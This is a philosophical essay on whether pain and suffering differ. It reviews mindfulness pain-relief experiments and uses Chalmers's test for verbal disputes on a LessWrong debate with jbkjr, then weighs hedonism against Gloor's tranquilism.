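Beginners can get relief quickly. In *Brain Mechanisms Supporting the Modulation of Pain by Mindfulness Meditation*, Zeidan, Martucci and colleagues (2011) gave healthy volunteers four days of training. When the volunteers meditated during painful stimulation, they rated the pain 57 per cent less unpleasant and 40 per cent less intense than at rest. The study had only 15 participants, according to Physiopedia's *Mindfulness Meditation in Chronic Pain Management*. Comparing meditation with rest also can't separate the effect of meditating from that of expecting it to work.

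In *Mindfulness Meditation-Based Pain Relief Employs Different Neural Mechanisms Than Placebo*, Zeidan, Emerson and colleagues (2015) therefore randomly assigned 75 people to four groups. Each group had four sessions of about 20 minutes before the final test, in which a probe repeatedly heated the calf to 49 °C for 12 seconds at a time.

The mindfulness group learned to follow the breath and to let thoughts and feelings pass without judging them. A second group believed they were learning mindfulness, but the instructor only told them every few minutes to take a deep breath "as we sit here in meditation". The placebo group received petroleum jelly and was told it was a painkilling cream. During training, the researchers secretly lowered the temperature after applying the cream so that it would seem to work. The last group listened to an audiobook about natural history. The table gives the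 change in each group's ratings during the final test.

| Group | People | Intensity | Unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | 17 | −27% | −44% |
| Sham meditation | 20 | −8% | −27% |
| Placebo cream | 19 | −11% | −13% |
| Audiobook | 19 | +14% | +18% |

Mindfulness reduced both ratings more than the placebo and the sham meditation did, so belief in a treatment doesn't fully explain the relief. But the sham meditators, who were not taught acceptance, reported a drop in unpleasantness more than half as large as the mindfulness group's. Slower breathing may have contributed to the relief in both meditation groups.

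It is also unclear whether the mindfulness group felt better because they resisted less. They were supposed to return their attention to the breath whenever it wandered, which would have drawn it away from the leg. This distraction could explain why the pain became less intense for these beginners but not for Perlman's and Zorn's experts, who were observing what they felt. But concentrating on a cross did little to help the people in Perlman's study, so distraction is probably not the whole explanation.

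*Disentangling self from pain* (Riegner, Posey and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 40 people to mindfulness training or an audiobook and again used heat of 49 °C. The meditators' intensity ratings fell by 32 per cent and their unpleasantness ratings by 33 per cent, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Mindfulness meditation can reduce pain, research finds*. These drops are almost equal, unlike those in Zeidan's experiments. People who felt more relief had weaker connections between the thalamus, which relays bodily signals, and the precuneus, a region involved in thinking about oneself. Riegner and colleagues propose that the meditators stopped relating the pain to themselves.

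A follow-up, *Mindfulness meditation and placebo modulate distinct multivariate neural signatures to reduce pain* (2024), measured patterns of brain activity that researchers had linked to different aspects of pain. According to NCCIH's *Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Different Brain Patterns To Reduce Pain*, one pattern tracks the intensity of pain, another tracks the negative emotions around it, and a third reflects expectations and other psychological influences. Mindfulness reduced the first two, while the placebo cream reduced only the third.

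The follow-up pooled data from two earlier trials with 115 people in total, which matches Zeidan's 75 and Riegner's 40. Its scans still add evidence beyond the ratings. The brain pattern for negative emotion weakened, which would be surprising if the meditators had felt just as bad as before and only minded it less. The simplest reading is that the pain felt less bad to them.

UC San Diego's *Brain Scans Reveal that Mindfulness Meditation for Pain Is Not a Placebo* reports that the cream lowered people's pain, but also says that it left their "underlying experience of pain" unaffected. The second claim is too strong, because an unchanged brain pattern is a poor reason to tell people that their experience has not changed.

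### Why lower unpleasantness proves so little

The clearest result across these studies is that meditators find pain less unpleasant. Felt-quality theorists, Bain and Heathwood can all explain why meditators suffer less without appealing to the attitude view. A felt-quality theorist can say that acceptance changes how the pain feels, Bain that the pain represents something as less bad for the meditator, and Heathwood that the meditator wants less strongly for the sensation to stop.

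The instructions volunteers receive also make their unpleasantness ratings hard to interpret. Using the standard comparison with a radio, Zeidan and colleagues told volunteers that unpleasantness depends on intensity and on "other factors which may affect you". Someone who is tired of the pain and wants it to end might reasonably count that as part of its unpleasantness. A defender of the attitude view could therefore say that the ratings mix unpleasantness with resistance, and that a purer measure of unpleasantness might not have fallen. That may be right, but then the ratings can't be evidence for the attitude view either.

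Expectations are another difficulty, especially in studies of experts. People who have meditated for decades know that they are supposed to be calm about pain, and many have heard the parable of the second arrow. Training can create similar expectations in beginners. In the trial reported in *Neurobiological Aspects of Mindfulness in Pain Autoregulation*, the trainers avoided the word "pain" and left participants to decide whether meditation was relevant to it. The mindfulness training did not reduce pain. This doesn't prove that expectation explains the other results, because people may not use a skill on pain unless they are told to.

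In *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training*, researchers randomly assigned healthy people to a mindfulness course (28 people), a health-enhancement programme (32) or a waiting list (31). Mindfulness reduced the brain pattern associated with signals of harm more than the health programme did. But according to MDedge's *Neural signatures*, people on the health programme also rated the pain as less unpleasant afterwards, so a course may be able to make pain less unpleasant without teaching mindfulness.

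Random assignment also deals with self-selection. People with 10,000 hours of meditation chose to practice that much, and perhaps those who can sit still with aching knees are the ones who keep going. Zorn's experts separated unpleasantness from intensity even when they were supposed to be distracting themselves, which could be a lasting effect of practice or a trait they had before they started.

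The pain in these experiments is also much milder than that of a kidney stone. The heat in Zeidan's 2015 experiment caused no injury, and the volunteers knew they could lift their leg away at any time. The researchers had also used a first session to identify people who were too sensitive to tolerate it. Pain is easier to accept when it is harmless, will soon end and can be stopped at will. Patients usually have none of these advantages. A 2016 meta-analysis by Hilton and colleagues found only a small effect of mindfulness on chronic pain, and the studies varied too much for firm conclusions.

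### Measuring aversion separately

*The Two Arrows of Pain* (Nicolardi, Simione and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the parable of the arrows. The researchers recruited 12 Buddhist monks and nuns with an average of about 26,000 hours of practice, and 12 people with 50 to 250 hours. Everyone received 120 brief electric shocks to the hand, adjusted so that each person found them moderately painful. After each shock, participants rated their pain, their aversion and how much they identified with the pain as "my pain".

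They did this at rest and during three practices: focusing on the breath, open monitoring, and loving-kindness meditation, in which people try to feel acceptance and friendliness towards themselves, others and whatever they are experiencing. The researchers had expected loving-kindness to reduce aversion most.

In the less experienced group, aversion fell by 9 points on a 100-point scale during breath meditation, 10 during open monitoring and 13 during loving-kindness. Pain fell by 6, 7 and 9 points, though the drop during breath meditation was not statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, however, both breath meditation and open monitoring reduced pain. So even fairly inexperienced people can reduce their aversion to a shock, and their pain tends to fall with it.

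The monks and nuns reported no significant change in aversion during any of the practices. They also did not report significantly less aversion than the other group to begin with, which counts against the explanation that decades of training had already reduced their aversion and left little for an hour of meditation to change. They did need a stronger current before they felt any pain, so the training may have changed how much a shock hurt them, rather than how much aversion they felt to a shock that hurt a given amount. This is tentative, because each group had only 12 people.

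Nicolardi and colleagues also tested whether the ratings after one shock predicted the ratings after the next. Among the monks and nuns, aversion predicted later pain and pain predicted later aversion. In the less experienced group, pain predicted later aversion, but aversion did not predict later pain. The researchers trust the monks and nuns more because they are practised at observing their minds. They also argue, from Buddhist psychology and neuroscience, that aversion probably has some influence on pain in the less experienced group. But the experiment was supposed to test Buddhist psychology. And even when one rating predicts another, it may not cause it, since something else, such as growing tiredness, could affect both.

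The experiment can't settle the dispute about suffering because it used a single rating of pain for both intensity and unpleasantness, so we can't tell whether the shocks remained equally unpleasant while aversion to them fell. The researchers combined intensity and unpleasantness to limit the number of ratings to three, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

The aversion scale also combines wanting to be rid of a sensation with minding the whole unpleasant experience, which Brady distinguishes. Participants rated "wanting to avoid the stimulus and the related experience", so a rating of 40 could reflect either or both.

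Zorn and colleagues later looked for the traits that best predict how unpleasant people find pain. *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain* reports that the best predictor was "cognitive defusion", the ability to step back from thoughts and feelings. People who were better at this found pain less unpleasant, but not less intense. If stepping back is a way of resisting less, this again suggests that unpleasantness falls along with resistance.

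### People who say they no longer suffer

Meditators' descriptions seem to provide evidence that the experiments lack. jbkjr, for example, says that pain without aversion still feels bad but involves no suffering, which is the combination the attitude view requires. However, anyone who accepts jbkjr's definition of suffering will report no suffering when they notice no aversion, however bad the pain feels.

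A reader of jbkjr's post described a small experiment in which they paid attention to the "distance" between itching and not itching. The itch felt worse when the distance seemed larger, and the reader could make it seem larger or smaller at will. This is a vivid description of resistance, but the itch itself felt more or less bad as the distance changed, so the report fits a desire theory of unpleasantness at least as well as the attitude view.

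Qualia Computing's *The Supreme State of Unconsciousness* contains messages from Roger Thisdell, who said that in May 2021 he had reached "fourth path", which corresponds to classical Buddhist enlightenment. Some weeks later he listened to a North Korean defector describe starvation and human trafficking, and cried for half an hour. He says he didn't feel he was suffering and didn't mind the crying at all.

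This sounds like sorrow without suffering, and Thisdell uses the word "mind". But he also says he was crying "from a place of still really high well-being", and many people cry at films without feeling bad overall. If he felt good overall, Mayerfeld's version of the valence view also implies that he was not suffering. A better test would be an experience he found very unpleasant overall, such as a migraine.

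Thisdell's other remarks don't fit the attitude view well. He describes negative valence as a "contraction" and thinks getting rid of it matters most. If a contraction is a kind of resistance, then on his account an experience stops feeling bad when the resistance goes. Korsgaard would agree, but Brady would not. Thisdell also says that permanent unconsciousness would be better than any experience, which is surprising from someone whose usual mood is so good.

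The blog quotes five criteria for fourth path from Daniel Ingram, who wrote *Mastering the Core Teachings of the Buddha*. A person at this stage has no sense of being an observer at the centre of experience or an agent who controls it. These facts are obvious to the person, don't change with moods or meditative states, and leave nothing further to work out. None of the criteria mentions pain or suffering. Someone could meet all five and still find a toothache awful, so claiming to have reached fourth path in Ingram's sense is not the same as claiming to have stopped suffering.

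Ingram also gives a reason to be cautious about such claims. Before reaching fourth path, Ingram many times believed for weeks or months that the work was finished, then noticed some subtle exception, over a period of about five years. If an experienced meditator can be wrong for months about whether a sense of self has gone, others can presumably be wrong about whether resistance has gone. They may be especially likely to miss any that remains when they are in little pain.

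These reports are still worth taking seriously. Thisdell had been through suicidal depression and could compare his new state with it, so it is reasonable to believe he feels much better than he used to. But the valence view would count feeling better as suffering less.

### What a decisive experiment would measure

An experiment that could decide between the views would need each participant to rate four things separately during the same pain: its intensity, its unpleasantness, how much they are resisting it and how much they are suffering. The researchers would also have to specify what they meant by resistance. "How much do you want this experience to stop?" would fit Brady's view, while "How far can you be all right with this going on?" would be closer to jbkjr's.

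Unpleasantness tends to fall when people accept a pain, so the researchers would then have to raise it again. They could adapt the method of Grant, who gave the Zen meditators hotter stimuli than other people so that both groups would rate the intensity about the same. To match unpleasantness instead, researchers could raise the temperature for people who had learned acceptance until they found the heat as unpleasant as an untrained group did. If the trained people resisted the heat less and also said they suffered less, this would support the attitude view. If they resisted less but suffered just as much, it would support the valence view. If nobody could find the heat equally unpleasant while resisting it less, that would be evidence for a desire theory.

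The participants should never have heard that suffering is pain times resistance, or they might calculate their suffering from the formula. The comparison group should receive a training that they expect to help just as much. The researchers would also be wise to supplement ratings with a test of behavior. For example, they could announce that the heat will last another minute and offer to stop it for a small part of the participant's fee. Someone who says she isn't resisting but pays every time probably still wants the pain to end, although by jbkjr's standard she might be at peace with it.

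Even a clear result would apply only to pain that ethics committees allow researchers to cause. To learn about severe pain, researchers would have to work with patients already in it, such as people having burns dressed, and ask them about unpleasantness, resistance and suffering separately. They could offer training in acceptance alongside painkillers, but not instead of them.

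## How much of the disagreement is about words

Suppose someone ran that experiment, and a trained meditator rated the heat at 7 for unpleasantness and 0 for resistance. She might rate her suffering at 7 or at 0 depending on what she took "suffering" to mean, even though her experience would be the same either way. People who argue about whether she suffers may therefore disagree about what she experiences, or only about what the word means.

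### Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute

*Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, begins with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree with a squirrel on its trunk, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who agree about where the man and the squirrel are at every moment can disagree only about what the phrase means.

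Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some word means. People often can't define the words they use, so asking for definitions may not reveal whether this has happened. He suggests a test instead:

1. Ban the contested word and its synonyms.
2. In the remaining vocabulary, look for a sentence that the two sides still disagree about and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
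3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about something other than words. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

If people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they may have nothing left to disagree about. A disagreement about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can continue without the word "murderer", because people can still disagree about what he did with a knife.

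When each side has its own definition of a word, they can split the word with subscripts instead of banning it. Chalmers, for example, splits free will into freedom₁, the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂, the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. The two sides may still disagree about which of these moral responsibility requires, or they may find that they agree about both.

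The same treatment works for Brady's disagreement with Corns about whether the idler who is about to lose his allowance is already suffering. Both can agree that the idler's way of life is in trouble and that he feels fine. Any remaining disagreement must be about something else, such as whether disrupted agency matters as much as feeling bad.

The test fails for some basic words, because banning them leaves people unable to state a real disagreement. Two people could agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. They couldn't state that disagreement without "conscious", "experience" or similar words. Chalmers calls such disputes "bedrock" and thinks that some moral disputes, which depend on words like "ought", are probably among them.

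Cohnitz notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020) that if a dispute is merely verbal, it seems right to declare it over. But according to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words with care. Internet commenters are less careful, but the exchange below is useful because both sides explain what they mean and keep answering each other.

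### "Suffering Is Not Pain"

In "Suffering Is Not Pain", a June 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, jbkjr complains that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, keep confusing suffering with pain, even when reducing suffering is their main aim. One of jbkjr's targets is Magnus Vinding, who defines suffering as "an overall bad feeling, or state of consciousness", a definition very close to Mayerfeld's.

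jbkjr defines pain as "an unpleasant physical sensation or emotional experience", and suffering as the unsatisfactoriness that arises from craving, aversion and clinging. Both feel bad. In the comments, jbkjr adds that there is suffering if and only if there is craving or aversion. Half of this is true by definition. The other half, that craving and aversion always bring suffering with them, is a claim about how people feel, and it could be false.

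jbkjr and S. Benjamin Fink could both endorse the sentence "suffering is not pain" while making different claims. The blog post *pain without suffering* (2011) describes Fink's work. Like jbkjr, he argues that pain and suffering are independent, but he groups suffering with unpleasantness. For him, then, pain without suffering doesn't feel bad, whereas for jbkjr it does. Chalmers points out that agreement, like disagreement, can be merely verbal.

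### Three objections and jbkjr's answers

One reader brought up Channa, the monk who killed himself because of his pain. If Channa wasn't suffering, the reader wrote, then not suffering "isn't all it's cracked up to be". jbkjr asked whether the reader would rather have suffering on top of such pain. The reader answered that in English, pain so severe that someone might prefer not to exist is an uncontroversial example of suffering. The reader added that someone who hears that Buddhism can end suffering for good will expect never to feel such pain again, and could fairly complain of "a bit of a bait-and-switch". jbkjr replied that Buddhism never promised an end to pain and isn't to blame if novices expect one.

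jbkjr's question was a good one, because severe pain with suffering added is presumably worse than severe pain alone. But the answer about novices assumes that they should already know jbkjr's meaning of the word. They expect pain like Channa's to end because they heard an ordinary English word and understood it in the ordinary way. The Pali word wouldn't have corrected them either, since *dukkha* covers bodily pain too.

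Another reader compared this to being offered a chocolate cookie by someone who then explains that they use "chocolate", "cookie" and "you" in unusual senses. To remove the misleading associations, the reader suggested replacing the Buddhist terms with labels and teaching that untranslatable-1 causes untranslatable-2, but that people who do a lot of untranslatable-3 get untranslatable-4 instead. This is close to Chalmers's method and shows its limits, because labels that avoid misleading people also give them no reason to take up untranslatable-3. To be useful, the replacements have to be words that both sides already understand. jbkjr answered that the Buddhist terms refer to experiences people can notice for themselves.

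A second objection was to the claim in jbkjr's post that aversion, not pain, causes suffering. A reader pointed out that pain might cause aversion, which then causes suffering. If you stab someone, the reader argued, it is fair to say that the pain caused the aversion, even if one monk in a million would feel none. jbkjr had some sympathy for this in particular cases but declined to say that pain causes aversion in general, and cited the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation to argue that suffering depends on aversion but not on pain, because pain and suffering can each occur without the other.

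Lewis's account supports the reader. On this account, whether one particular event caused another depends on whether the second would have happened without the first. If the stabbed man had felt no pain, he would have had no aversion to it and wouldn't have suffered from it, so the pain was a cause of his suffering. Other people's suffering without pain doesn't change this, just as a house fire caused by faulty wiring doesn't show that lightning never burns houses down.

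The third objection is a form of the Euthyphro argument. A reader wondered whether what jbkjr called suffering was just the frustration of a strong desire, such as the desire to avoid pain. But people want to avoid pain because it makes them suffer, and that would explain nothing if suffering were just having an unwanted pain. jbkjr answered that people are averse to pain because it feels bad, and that this aversion then makes them suffer. jbkjr also denied that suffering is frustration.

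This answer avoids the circle, but it also brings the two sides closer together. Both now say that pain feels bad before anyone is averse to it, and that people are averse to it because it feels bad. The reader calls that bad feeling "suffering" and jbkjr doesn't, but jbkjr has granted nearly everything a defender of the valence view would want.

### The dispute without the disputed words

To apply Chalmers's test, we have to ban "pain", "suffering", "resist", and related words such as "aversion" and "dukkha". We can still express most of what these words mean by saying whether an experience *feels bad* and whether the person is *all right with it*. The second expression comes from jbkjr's account of aversion.

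In these words, jbkjr says that an experience can feel bad to someone who is all right with it, that not being all right with it adds a second bad feeling, and that people can learn to be free of the second feeling. A defender of the valence view says that what matters is how bad a person feels, whatever the source. The table applies both positions to the four test cases. jbkjr doesn't discuss the indifferent patient, but the verdict on that case follows from defining pain as unpleasant.

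| Case | jbkjr's verdict | Verdict on the valence view | In neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary sufferer | Pain and suffering | Suffering | Both: the toothache feels very bad, and the person is not all right with it |
| The indifferent patient | Neither pain nor suffering | No suffering | Both: the pinprick doesn't feel bad, and the patient is all right with it |
| The craver | Suffering without pain | Suffering, if the craving feels bad enough | jbkjr: she is not all right without the drug, and this always feels bad. Valence view: she is not all right without it, and this may feel bad |
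| The accepting meditator | Pain without suffering | Suffering, if the burning feels bad enough | Both: the burning feels bad, and she is all right with it |

The two sides disagree most sharply about the accepting meditator, yet they can describe her in the same way. If they both believe the description, the question of whether she is "really" suffering is about words, like the question about the squirrel. jbkjr might object that the narrow definition best fits what people find when they look closely at their experience. But looking closely may reveal two kinds of bad feeling without determining which of them should be called "suffering".

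The argument about causes is also mostly about words. Both sides accept that people usually mind what feels very bad, and that there may be exceptions. Whether this is enough to say that pain causes aversion "in general" depends on what "in general" means.

The method also resolves an apparent contradiction in a story of Daniel Ingram's that came up in the comments. Someone asked one of Ingram's teachers, whom Ingram considers fully awakened, whether he was suffering, and he said he wasn't. But Ingram knew that the teacher's life contained plenty of "real, ordinary, straightforward misery". jbkjr pointed out that Ingram elsewhere distinguishes "fundamental" from "conventional" suffering, which works like a pair of subscripts. The teacher could have had no fundamental suffering but plenty of conventional suffering. This makes his answer consistent with his life, though it doesn't show that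 it was true.

Distinguishing senses of "suffering" resolves less of the disagreement over the temperature model in *In What Sense Is Life Suffering?*, which treats ordinary pleasures as small amounts of suffering. Someone who accepts the model and someone who rejects it can agree that a good meal feels good and that nirvana would feel better. But however they use the word, they still disagree about whether good and bad feelings are amounts of one thing.

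### The disagreements that survive

Four disagreements remain after the contested words have gone:

1. Can an experience feel bad to someone who has nothing at all against it?
2. Can anyone be all right with an experience that feels extremely bad, and can ordinary people learn to be?
3. Does craving always feel bad, even when the person is about to get what she craves?
4. If someone is all right with an experience that feels extremely bad, is it still bad for her?

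**Accepting a slight pain.** Most people can work through a slight headache. It feels a little bad and they would rather not have it, but they accept it, as the accepting meditator does, without needing to meditate. The two sides don't disagree about this case, because most defenders of the valence view would also say that the headache isn't suffering, since it is too mild.

It is harder to say whether the headache could feel bad to someone without even a slight preference against it. Heathwood's theory implies that it couldn't, and Rachels's implies that it could. This disagreement is about what unpleasantness is, and it would remain if English had no word for suffering. jbkjr doesn't have to take a side, because on jbkjr's view people who have stopped suffering keep their preferences.

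The word "mind" can cause the same trouble. Someone might say that everybody who feels something unpleasant minds it. A footnote in *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* points out that a claim about minding unpleasantness could be true by definition, if "to mind" means to pay attention to it or to find it aversive. So we may have to ban "mind" as well before we can tell whether such a claim is about people or only about the word.

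The main factual disagreement is whether a person can be all right while in severe pain. One reader of jbkjr's post doubted that even the Buddha could have avoided suffering from the most severe kinds of pain, and thought it arrogant to call suffering optional. Another guessed that a reasonably sane adult who lost all emotional reaction to a pain would find it perhaps half as bad, but added that strong enough pain can overwhelm even very experienced meditators.

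jbkjr answered partly from personal experience: "I do not suffer." jbkjr also thought that most people could suffer at least 50 per cent less if they practised mindfulness seriously. This sounds like agreement with the reader who said "half", but the two estimates measure different things. Suppose the reader is right that people's reactions account for half of how bad their pain is. If practice then halves those reactions, the total falls by only a quarter. Someone who heard "50 per cent less suffering" and expected to feel half as bad would be disappointed.

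jbkjr's testimony is hard to evaluate for a similar reason. Given jbkjr's definition, "I do not suffer" doesn't tell us how bad the worst pain was during that time. jbkjr does mention that Ingram had kidney stones after awakening, and would be very surprised if Ingram said that craving had arisen and caused suffering. That is a prediction about someone else's experience. It would be more useful to hear from Ingram how bad the pain felt, and whether it was possible to be all right with it at the worst moment.

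Whether ordinary people can learn this is a separate question. A reader argued that those with the most to gain often have the least time and energy for training. Someone with a chronic illness, for example, may be more worried about getting through the day's chores or keeping a job. jbkjr agreed that this was important, but suggested that people may need less comfort to start than Westerners suppose, since many people in difficult circumstances in India make time to meditate. Neither gave figures. The reader's concern is reasonable even if every claim about expert meditators is true.

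jbkjr holds that craving makes people suffer even if they get what they crave. This is plausible for an addict waiting for a dealer, but less so for a child on the night before her birthday. She would be inconsolable if the presents didn't come, so she isn't all right without them, yet she seems to be having a wonderful time. One reader made the related point that when a good thing is almost certain to happen, it seems better to want it and look forward to it than not to.

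jbkjr could say that the child's excitement contains some tension that she would notice if she paid attention. Perhaps it does, but a little tension inside a very pleasant evening doesn't make her feel bad overall. If jbkjr calls the tension "suffering" however small it is, then the claim may be true, but it is much less alarming than it sounds.

**Whether accepted pain is still bad.** jbkjr agrees that pain feels bad even without aversion, but calls relieving it "merely palliative" because the cause of suffering remains. He also warns people who want to reduce suffering against focusing on pain instead. This suggests that people have a weaker claim to help with a terrible feeling if they accept it, which a defender of the valence view would deny.

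This disagreement is hard to restate without the word "bad", because the alternatives, such as "worth preventing" or "a reason to help", mean much the same. If Chalmers is right about moral words, this is because the two sides disagree about a concept too basic to explain in other terms, so the difficulty isn't a sign that the dispute is verbal.

Chalmers also suggests asking what depends on how a dispute is resolved. A reader of jbkjr's post similarly asked which neglected causes would look more promising to a donor who distinguished pain from suffering. Psychotherapy was the obvious candidate, but a charity evaluator was already recommending it. jbkjr suggested little else besides more research on how far meditation reduces suffering, and continued to support existing organisations. So the distinction currently changes little about where donors should give. Almost everyone who feels terrible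 also minds feeling that way, so helping people with one usually helps them with the other.

### Whether it matters which word we use

A dispute can be verbal and still important. Chalmers mentions "torture" and "terrorism", words that affect how people respond to what they describe. "Suffering" has a similar effect. If a nurse wrote that a patient was "in pain but not suffering", most colleagues would conclude that the patient didn't need urgent help. On jbkjr's definition, the note could be true of a patient who felt dreadful and badly wanted morphine, as long as she was at peace with not having it yet.

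Chalmers borrows the phrase "ethics of terminology" from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce for questions about what words ought to mean. He thinks astronomers were debating such a question when they argued about Pluto, namely which use of "planet" would serve them best.

One merit of jbkjr's use of "suffering" is that a separate word can draw people's attention to something they have overlooked. One reader who gets bad migraines every few weeks found that it helped greatly to move attention to the spot where the migraine was most intense. The reader concluded that the migraine had caused the pain, but that trying in vain not to feel it had caused the suffering. This seems useful to notice, and having separate words for pain and suffering helped the reader describe it.

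However, "aversion" would have described it just as well, without suggesting that people who accept a migraine are no longer badly off. The Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how much pain farmed animals experience, avoids the word "suffering" and uses "pain" for negative feelings of any strength, physical or psychological. In an explanation that a reader quoted to jbkjr, the project's researchers say that "suffering" often implies severe states that come with fear or a loss of control. They add that nobody can yet determine objectively when an unpleasant state becomes suffering, and leave that judgement to the people who use their estimates.

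Researchers can avoid the word "suffering", but people advising the public probably can't. It is safer for them to keep "suffering" for feeling very bad, as most English speakers would expect, and to use "aversion" or "resistance" for what meditators learn to give up. The evidence supports "You can learn to resist pain less, and it will probably feel less bad" better than it supports "suffering is optional", though the second is more memorable.

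Both sides in the exchange also appealed to ordinary English. jbkjr thought the phrase "he suffered the pain" shows that English speakers already distinguish pain from suffering, but it shows only that pain is one of the things a person can suffer. An old sense of "suffer", which survives in "to suffer fools gladly", means to put up with something, so in that sense the person who suffers a pain is the one who accepts it.

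The critic who brought up Channa had better evidence, because English speakers would surely say that a man in such pain was suffering. But Channa wanted to die, so he is a poor example of someone who was all right with his pain. The two views disagree about a person who sincerely says, "This feels terrible, and I'm all right with it going on." Hardly anyone has met such a person, so English speakers have had little need to decide whether to call her condition suffering. *Pain without suffering* reports Fink's warning against assuming that things we have always experienced together must be a single thing. People have almost always felt terrible and resisted it at the same time, and they may have used "suffering" for the combination without asking which part they meant.

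Suppose a survey found that most people would call her condition suffering. Chalmers allows that such findings can be evidence about more than words. If people think suffering is bad, and they use "suffering" for terrible feelings that someone accepts, they probably think those feelings are bad. But this would be evidence only of what they value, and they might change their minds after talking to her.

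## Which part is bad, and for whom

A woman who feels terrible and is at peace with it has no complaint, but she may still be badly off. To judge how much it matters to relieve her condition, a nurse needs to know whether an unpleasant experience is bad for someone who doesn't resist it. Agreeing on whether to call her condition suffering would not settle that. "Bad" here means bad in itself, apart from any effects. A burn may teach a child to keep away from the stove and still be bad for her while it hurts.

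Hedonists think the experience is bad because of how it feels. Others think only the felt need for a change is bad, so a pain that someone fully accepts does them no harm. The bad feeling and the resistance may also each be bad.

### Bad because of how it feels

Most people would probably give the hedonist answer first. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* gives the boldest version, arguing that the negative qualities of experience are bad by definition and that anyone in pain can observe this directly. If so, accepted pain is bad for as long as it has such a quality. But someone who thinks only resisted pain is bad will reject the definition, so the hedonist also needs examples.

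Bain describes Stan, who is enjoying a sunset when a sharp stone briefly hurts him. Bain says the pain makes things slightly worse for Stan even though it doesn't upset him. This comes close to being a case of pain that is bad without being resisted, but Stan may have wanted the pain gone during the second it lasted, and a person can want that without being upset. Bain also describes a torture victim who cries "I can't stand this" during a short burst of agony. He says that what she can't stand is the awful way it feels. This is plausible, and it suggests that people resist pain because something about it is already bad.

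In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Kahane accepts that a pain sensation is bad only when the person dislikes it, but he points out that people can feel dislike, just as they can feel fear. He thinks the bad thing is the whole state of disliking a sensation, and that it is bad because of what it is like to be in that state. He therefore rejects the inference philosophers often make, that the badness has nothing to do with how pain feels.

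His main argument is that the alternative has an absurd result. If an unfelt attitude made pain bad, two people could have exactly the same experience while one was in agony and the other was enjoying herself. People could also be wrong about whether they were suffering, as they sometimes are about what they want.

This is a good argument against unfelt attitudes. Kahane treats unpleasantness as felt dislike, so if the accepting meditator's pain still feels bad, she still dislikes it in his sense, and it is bad for her even if she has stopped struggling. If she no longer feels any dislike, the pain is no longer unpleasant, and she has no unpleasantness to accept.

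Some pains seem to be good for people. Swenson, in *Pain's Evils*, imagines a weightlifter who loves the burn in her muscles. She tries a drug that removes the burn without affecting her lifting, but she enjoys the workout less and won't take the drug again. When she later slips and tears a muscle slightly, she has the same sensation and curses it. A hedonist can say that only the second burn is unpleasant. Hawkins, in *Subjectivists Should Say*, allows for such cases by proposing that pain is bad because of how it feels unless the person likes, enjoys or values it.

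On this proposal, the meditator who accepts her pain is badly off unless her acceptance counts as a positive attitude. It probably doesn't, since accepting a pain is different from liking it. A monk who welcomes the ache in his knees as part of his training is a harder case, though he may value the training and not the ache.

### Tranquilism

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) argues that only the need for a change is bad, and credits Buddhism and Epicurus with the idea. On this view, a person's experience at a given moment is as good for her as it can be if and only if it contains no craving for change.

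A craving is a conscious need to change something about one's present experience. It can start with something absent, as when a smoker thinks of a cigarette, or with something present, such as tight shoes. A stronger craving makes the moment worse. Like jbkjr, Gloor distinguishes cravings from calmer preferences.

Tranquilism holds that when a moment is already free of craving, pleasure doesn't make it better and pain doesn't make it worse. These are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse.

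Gloor supports the claim about pleasure with an example of contentment. You are half asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning, neither thirsty nor cold, with no need to get up. You learn that you could have the most intense pleasure of your life nearby. You would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get it, it would last two hours, and you would remember none of it in the morning. You might go because you want a life with a lot of pleasure in it, or because you start to imagine the experience and crave it. But Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed. A hedonist would have to say you were giving up something very good to avoid a minute of cold.

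The example makes it plausible that a contented person has no problem to solve. It doesn't show that her contentment is as good as bliss, because people can turn down good things without having anything to complain about. It also has no bearing on pain, since the person in bed isn't in any.

For the claim about pain, Gloor relies on pain asymbolia and on Buddhist reports of people detaching from their pain. Asymbolia is weak support, because the patients' pain is probably not unpleasant, and a hedonist would agree that it isn't bad. The philosopher R. M. Hare says in *Pain and evil* (1964) that he has had a sensation of pain without disliking it. In a passage Swenson quotes, Hare compares this to diving into cold water repeatedly until one no longer minds how one's skin feels. But Hare adds that the same cold can be unpleasant or invigorating depending on mood, so the cold may no longer be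 unpleasant to a diver who has stopped minding it.

Many people will object that holding one's newborn child is better than lying contentedly in bed. Gloor replies that much of the value of such moments comes from what they mean in a person's life. If the memories behind the moment were fake, having it rather than lying in bed would be more like eating pizza instead of potatoes. Pizza may give more pleasure, but someone absorbed in eating potatoes isn't missing anything. He also suggests that people underrate contentment because what they call a neutral state usually contains slight discomfort or boredom, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued.

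One of jbkjr's readers described a less attractive way to be free of craving: depression that sometimes takes the form of anhedonia, in which nothing appeals. The reader wrote that lying around all day in that state involved no suffering, but nothing good either. If there was really no craving, tranquilism implies that those days were as good as experience can be. Gloor could reply that they were bad because the reader made no progress toward their goals, or that the reader had a faint wish to feel different. The first reply is reasonable, since tranquilism covers only the value of experiences and allows other things to matter. But tranquilism would still imply that a day of anhedonia is as good an experience as a day of joy.

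Gloor similarly thinks that dreamless sleep is as good as the happiest experience, and that an empty world would be better in one respect than a world with a great deal of happiness and a little suffering. He says other reasons, including what the people in the populated world want, can outweigh this.

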